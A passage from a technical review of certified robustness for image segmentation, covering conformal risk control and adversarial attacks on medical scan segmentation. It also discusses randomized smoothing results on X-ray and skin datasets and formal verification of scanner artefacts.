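Conformal methods also address a different question, namely how much of the true area a segmentation misses on images it has not seen. Conformal risk control labels a pixel as lesion when its estimated probability reaches a threshold λ, and chooses λ on n calibration images with known outlines. *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) describes the version for the false negative rate. In effect, one takes the highest λ for which

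(sum of the n false negative rates + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 99 calibration images and α = 10%, the sum of their false negative rates can be at most 9. The segmentation will then miss, on average, at most 10% of the lesion pixels in a new image from the same source. *Anatomically-aware conformal prediction for medical image segmentation with random walks* (2026) gives the smallest usable n as 9 images for α = 10% and 99 for α = 1%.

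Unlike a robustness certificate, this guarantee concerns correctness. But it holds only on average, so the method may miss one patient's lesion completely. It limits only missed pixels, so a model could meet it by labelling far too many pixels as lesion. It also assumes that new images resemble the calibration images, and an attack breaks that assumption.

Researchers have begun to combine the two kinds of guarantee. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) replaces each score with the worst value an attack within the budget could give it, so the predicted set of labels still contains the right one as often as promised. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) gets a similar guarantee from a single noisy copy of each input. Neither controls the share of missed pixels in a segmentation. As *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*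 points out, doing so under attack requires the worst-case loss on every calibration image, which is itself a certification problem. The knapsack method of Massena and colleagues bounds the worst-case false negative rate in a fraction of a second, so it could be used for this step, though their paper does not try this.

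## Medical images

Hospitals use segmentation networks to outline organs, tumours and blood vessels in scans. In radiotherapy, for example, software marks the organs near a tumour so that the treatment plan can spare them. If the outline misses part of an organ, the plan may expose that part to radiation. If a tumour's outline is too small, some of the tumour may go untreated.

### Tampering and scanner artefacts

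Networks that segment medical scans are as fragile as those for street scenes. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models*, Malik, Saeed and colleagues (2024) attacked six networks that segment 3D scans. On clean MRI scans of the heart, the networks had Dice scores between 76 and 90. An attack that changed each value in the scan by at most 8 grey levels lowered the scores by 61.5 points on average, while random noise lowered them by only 1.3 points.

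That attacker knew the network's weights. Someone tampering with hospital files may have to design the attack on a different network and hope it also works on the target. On abdominal CT scans, the same kind of attack, built on one network and used against five others, lowered their scores by only 1.3 points. But an attack that removes selected frequencies from the scan lowered them by 43 points, so keeping the weights secret is not a reliable defence.

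An attack can also look like an ordinary flaw in the image. Dietrich and McShannon (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound*, amplified speckle, the grainy pattern normal in ultrasound, along the edges of nodules. According to *LatAtk*, earlier research found that attacks succeed with smaller changes on medical images than on everyday photographs, but are easier to detect because they also alter areas far from the lesion.

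Ordinary variation between scanners is probably a more common problem than tampering. VeriVITAL's *Medical Imaging*, a tutorial on verifying medical networks, lists three kinds: uneven sensitivity of the receiving coil in MRI, which brightens some regions and darkens others; calibration and display settings, which change the contrast; and random noise from the sensor. The first two change neighbouring pixels together, whereas most certificates allow every pixel to change independently. DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam consider such independent changes of little direct use for medical images.

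### The 2023 baseline

In 2023 Laousy and colleagues published the first certified segmentation of medical images. They used the same method as for street scenes, in which a diffusion model cleans each noisy copy before an ordinary network labels it. The diffusion model had learned from everyday photographs, not medical images. They tested it on a fifth of the images in each of five public collections:

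| Collection | Images | What the network outlines | Size in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSRT, chest X-rays | 247 | lungs, heart, clavicles | 512 × 512 |
| Montgomery, chest X-rays | 138 | lungs | 512 × 512 |
| Shenzhen, chest X-rays | 662 | lungs | 512 × 512 |
| ISIC 2018, skin photographs | 2,694 | skin lesions | 384 × 512 |
| CVC-ClinicDB, colonoscopy | 612 | polyps | 288 × 384 |

All tests used 100 noisy copies, τ = 0.75 and α = 0.001. At these image sizes, a pixel needs 97 matching votes under the Bonferroni correction.

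The researchers tried three segmentation networks: U-Net, ResUNet++ and DeepLabV2. ResUNet++ did best overall. Its certified Dice scores were as follows, with the chest X-ray results coming from JSRT:

| Structure | SegCertify, R = 0.17 | Denoiser, R = 0.17 | SegCertify, R = 0.67 | Denoiser, R = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.90 |
| Heart | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.87 |
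| Clavicles | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Skin lesions | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.77 |

On colonoscopy images, one comparison gave the denoiser 0.45 and SegCertify 0.15, so neither outlined polyps well there.

As on street scenes, SegCertify's collapse at the larger radius is weak evidence against the method, because its network was trained at σ = 0.25 and tested at σ = 1.0. The comparison at R = 0.17 is fairer, and the denoiser does slightly worse than SegCertify there on the X-rays and better on skin lesions.

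Even where the scores are similar, the denoiser has the practical advantage that a hospital can keep its existing network. Training ResUNet++ with noise lowered its Dice on clean X-rays from 0.97 to 0.91 for lungs and from 0.93 to 0.84 for clavicles. Laousy and colleagues also trained three denoisers on the JSRT X-rays, one for each noise level, but the diffusion model still did better.

The choice of network can matter more than the choice of method. On the Shenzhen X-rays, raising R from 0.17 to 0.67 lowered the denoiser's score from 0.95 to 0.90 with ResUNet++ and from 0.80 to 0.04 with DeepLabV2.

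### Why small structures suffer most

At R = 0.67, ResUNet++ scores 0.28 on the clavicles, U-Net 0.23 and DeepLabV2 0.20, while scores on the lungs in the same X-rays are between 0.87 and 0.90. Much of the difference probably arises because abstentions gather at edges, and most pixels in a thin structure like the clavicle are near an edge.

To see how strong this effect is, take a "lung" of 160 × 320 pixels and a "clavicle" of 160 × 16, and suppose the method abstains on a strip just inside the edge. Counting these pixels as missed gives:

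| Width of the strip | Dice, lung | Dice, clavicle |
|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 8 pixels | 0.92 | 0 |

The denoiser's input size of 256 × 256 pixels makes this worse, since it presumably reduces a clavicle 16 pixels thick to 8. Laousy and colleagues observed that the abstained areas around the clavicles grew with the noise and that the borders of skin lesions became less sharp.

Very small, faint lesions limit the radius at which any network can certify correct labels. Suppose two X-rays are identical except that one shows a nodule of 10 × 10 pixels, 17 grey levels brighter than its surroundings. The ℓ2 distance between them is 10 × 17/255, or 0.67. A nodule pixel's label certified at that radius must be the same in both images, so it is wrong in one of them. To certify the right label in both at that radius, the nodule would need a contrast of about 34 grey levels. A larger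 certified radius is therefore not always better when the task is to find small, faint lesions. This limit does not explain the low scores for clavicles, because a clavicle of 2,560 pixels needs a contrast of only about 7 grey levels.

### Few abstentions, many wrong labels

Laousy and colleagues' own results show that a model can abstain rarely and still segment badly, although they write that a lower abstention rate means a better model. On skin lesions at R = 0.67, SegCertify abstained on 1% of pixels and had a Dice score of 0.00. If a lesion fills 20% of such an image, at least 19% of the image is wrongly certified as "healthy skin". The votes agreed on the same wrong label, as they did for the street-scene network trained without noise.

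A network that falls back on predicting "background" under heavy noise is a particular danger in medicine because most pixels in a scan are usually background. Such a network gets stable votes, few abstentions and respectable pixel accuracy, but misses the disease. The denoiser does not prevent this. In the Shenzhen test where DeepLabV2 scored 0.04, the method abstained on only 11% of pixels.

The certified Dice score does reveal such failures, as it measures how well the certified part of the outline matches the true one on the clean image. But it is not a lower bound on the Dice score under attack, because an attacker could turn abstained background pixels into false parts of the organ.

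The published Dice scores are much closer to a guarantee for large organs than for small ones. At R = 0.67, ResUNet++ abstained on 12% of each JSRT X-ray, or about 31,000 pixels. Suppose the clavicles fill 3% of the image, about 7,900 pixels, and all the clavicle pixels that the method missed are abstentions. If every abstained background pixel became "clavicle", the Dice score would fall from 0.28 to about 0.08. Under the same assumptions, the score for lungs that fill 30% of the image would fall only from 0.90 to 0.80.

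### A radius of 0.67 on an X-ray

Even the largest radius in the study is small compared with what happens to real scans. A greyscale image of 512 × 512 pixels has 262,144 values. An attacker who spreads a budget of 0.67 evenly can change each one by about a third of a grey level. The table compares this radius with other changes to such an image:

| Change to the image | ℓ2 size | Multiple of the radius |
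|---|---|---|
| Largest certified change | 0.67 | 1 |
| Every pixel one grey level brighter | 2.0 | 3 |
| Random noise with a standard deviation of one grey level | 2.0 | 3 |
| Gamma (contrast) setting of 1.05 instead of 1, on a mid-grey image | 8.7 | 13 |
| Attack of 8 grey levels on every pixel | 16 | 24 |
| Darkening by 50 grey levels at the centre, fading to zero at the edge | 36 | 54 |

The radius is too pessimistic about random noise, however. If the scanner's noise is Gaussian and independent at each pixel, it adds to the smoothing noise. One grey level of scanner noise raises the total standard deviation from 0.25 to 0.25003. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard bound on the difference between two probability distributions, this shifts a pixel's average vote share by at most 4.5 percentage points. The same argument does not apply to changes in brightness or contrast because they push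 many pixels in the same direction.

### Verifying the artefact itself

A certificate for scanner artefacts can instead describe the artefact directly. Stuart and Duggirala (2025), in *Quantifying Robustness of Medical Image Segmentation Networks Using TensorStars*, did this for a U-Net that finds kidneys in 3D scans. They represent a set of possible scans as

a + α₁g₁ + … + α_m g_m,

where a is a reference scan, each g is a pattern of change, and linear constraints limit the numbers α. One of their artefacts is beam hardening, which makes the centre of an X-ray scan look too dark. It needs only one pattern, strongest at the centre and fading towards the edges, and one number for its strength.

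The program passes the whole set through the network layer by layer. Convolutions transform it exactly. The next step replaces negative values with zero, which is not linear where a value could be either positive or negative, so the program encloses the possible results there between straight lines. At the end, each voxel, the 3D equivalent of a pixel, has a range of possible scores. The range shows whether the voxel is certain to be labeled kidney, certain to be labeled background, or undecided. The method needs no noise or votes, and its guarantee applies to the original network.

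Verification takes so much computation that Stuart and Duggirala shrank the scans from 128 to 32 voxels per side, which left kidneys of about 75 to 160 voxels. In three scans, darkening the centre of one slice by 50 to 51 intensity units provably gave 18, 25 and 27 voxels the wrong label. These runs took between 15 and 84 hours. A test with more slices and a range of 50 to 150 units ran out of memory. Because the 50 to 51 range is so narrow, running the network once on a scan darkened by 50 units would have revealed nearly the same errors. The researchers estimate that full-resolution scans would require a method at least a thousand times more efficient.

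Other tools handle larger images by giving up the worst-case guarantee. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* analysed a lung segmentation network with 14.8 million parameters on 512 × 512 X-rays in 5.6 minutes per image. Two exact tools ran out of memory on the same task. The method's guarantee covers 99.9% of randomly drawn changes, with 99.7% confidence, but does not cover changes chosen by an attacker. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) include this approach in a general verification tool and state that the set of outputs it computes may omit some possible ones. Their tool also accepts 3D volumes, but not networks with attention layers, such as transformers.

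### Certified medical segmentation since 2023

Little work has built directly on the 2023 baseline. *CalCErt* (Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues, 2026) still cites it as the example of certified medical segmentation, but presents a method for classifiers. This method bounds how far an attack can distort a network's confidence, using the gradient at the original image to estimate how fast the confidence can change. The confidence may change faster elsewhere within the radius, so the bound is a useful estimate but not a proof. In tests with vision transformers at a radius of 0.1, the bound held for 90% to 99% of confidence ranges on familiar data, and for fewer on data from a different source.

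The Lipschitz networks of Massena and colleagues do come with a strict guarantee for segmentation. Their bound on the false negative rate limits how much of an object an attack can make the network miss. The calculation is the same for an organ or lesion as for a pedestrian.

Laousy and colleagues named 3D scans as their next step. The statistical requirements would be manageable. A scan with 128 voxels per side has 2,097,152 voxels, the same as the number of pixels in a full-size Cityscapes image, so 98 votes out of 100 are still enough at τ = 0.75. At 512 voxels per side, all 100 votes would have to agree, and a practical system would need more than 100. It would be harder to find a network or denoiser that works on very noisy volumes. Medical datasets often cover only 30 to 50 patients, according to Stuart and Duggirala, which makes training one difficult.

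Evidence so far on the robustness of large general-purpose medical models comes from attacks. Malik and colleagues found that SAM-Med3D, which was trained on a large collection of 3D scans, withstood attacks designed on other networks better than smaller models did. *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Vision-Language Models in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) tested models that take a written description of what to outline, and found that their scores on polyps, skin lesions and heart ultrasound fell as the attacks grew stronger. Smoothing with a denoiser could certify such models without retraining, but neither study tried this.

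Certification also remains some way from clinical use. Laousy and colleagues and Fillioux and colleagues both cite US Food and Drug Administration approval and European CE marking as reasons to want guarantees, but neither group describes a regulator or hospital using a certificate to assess a product. Slides from a US research project, *FMitF* (2024), say only that formal methods "may help improve trust" in medical image analysis.
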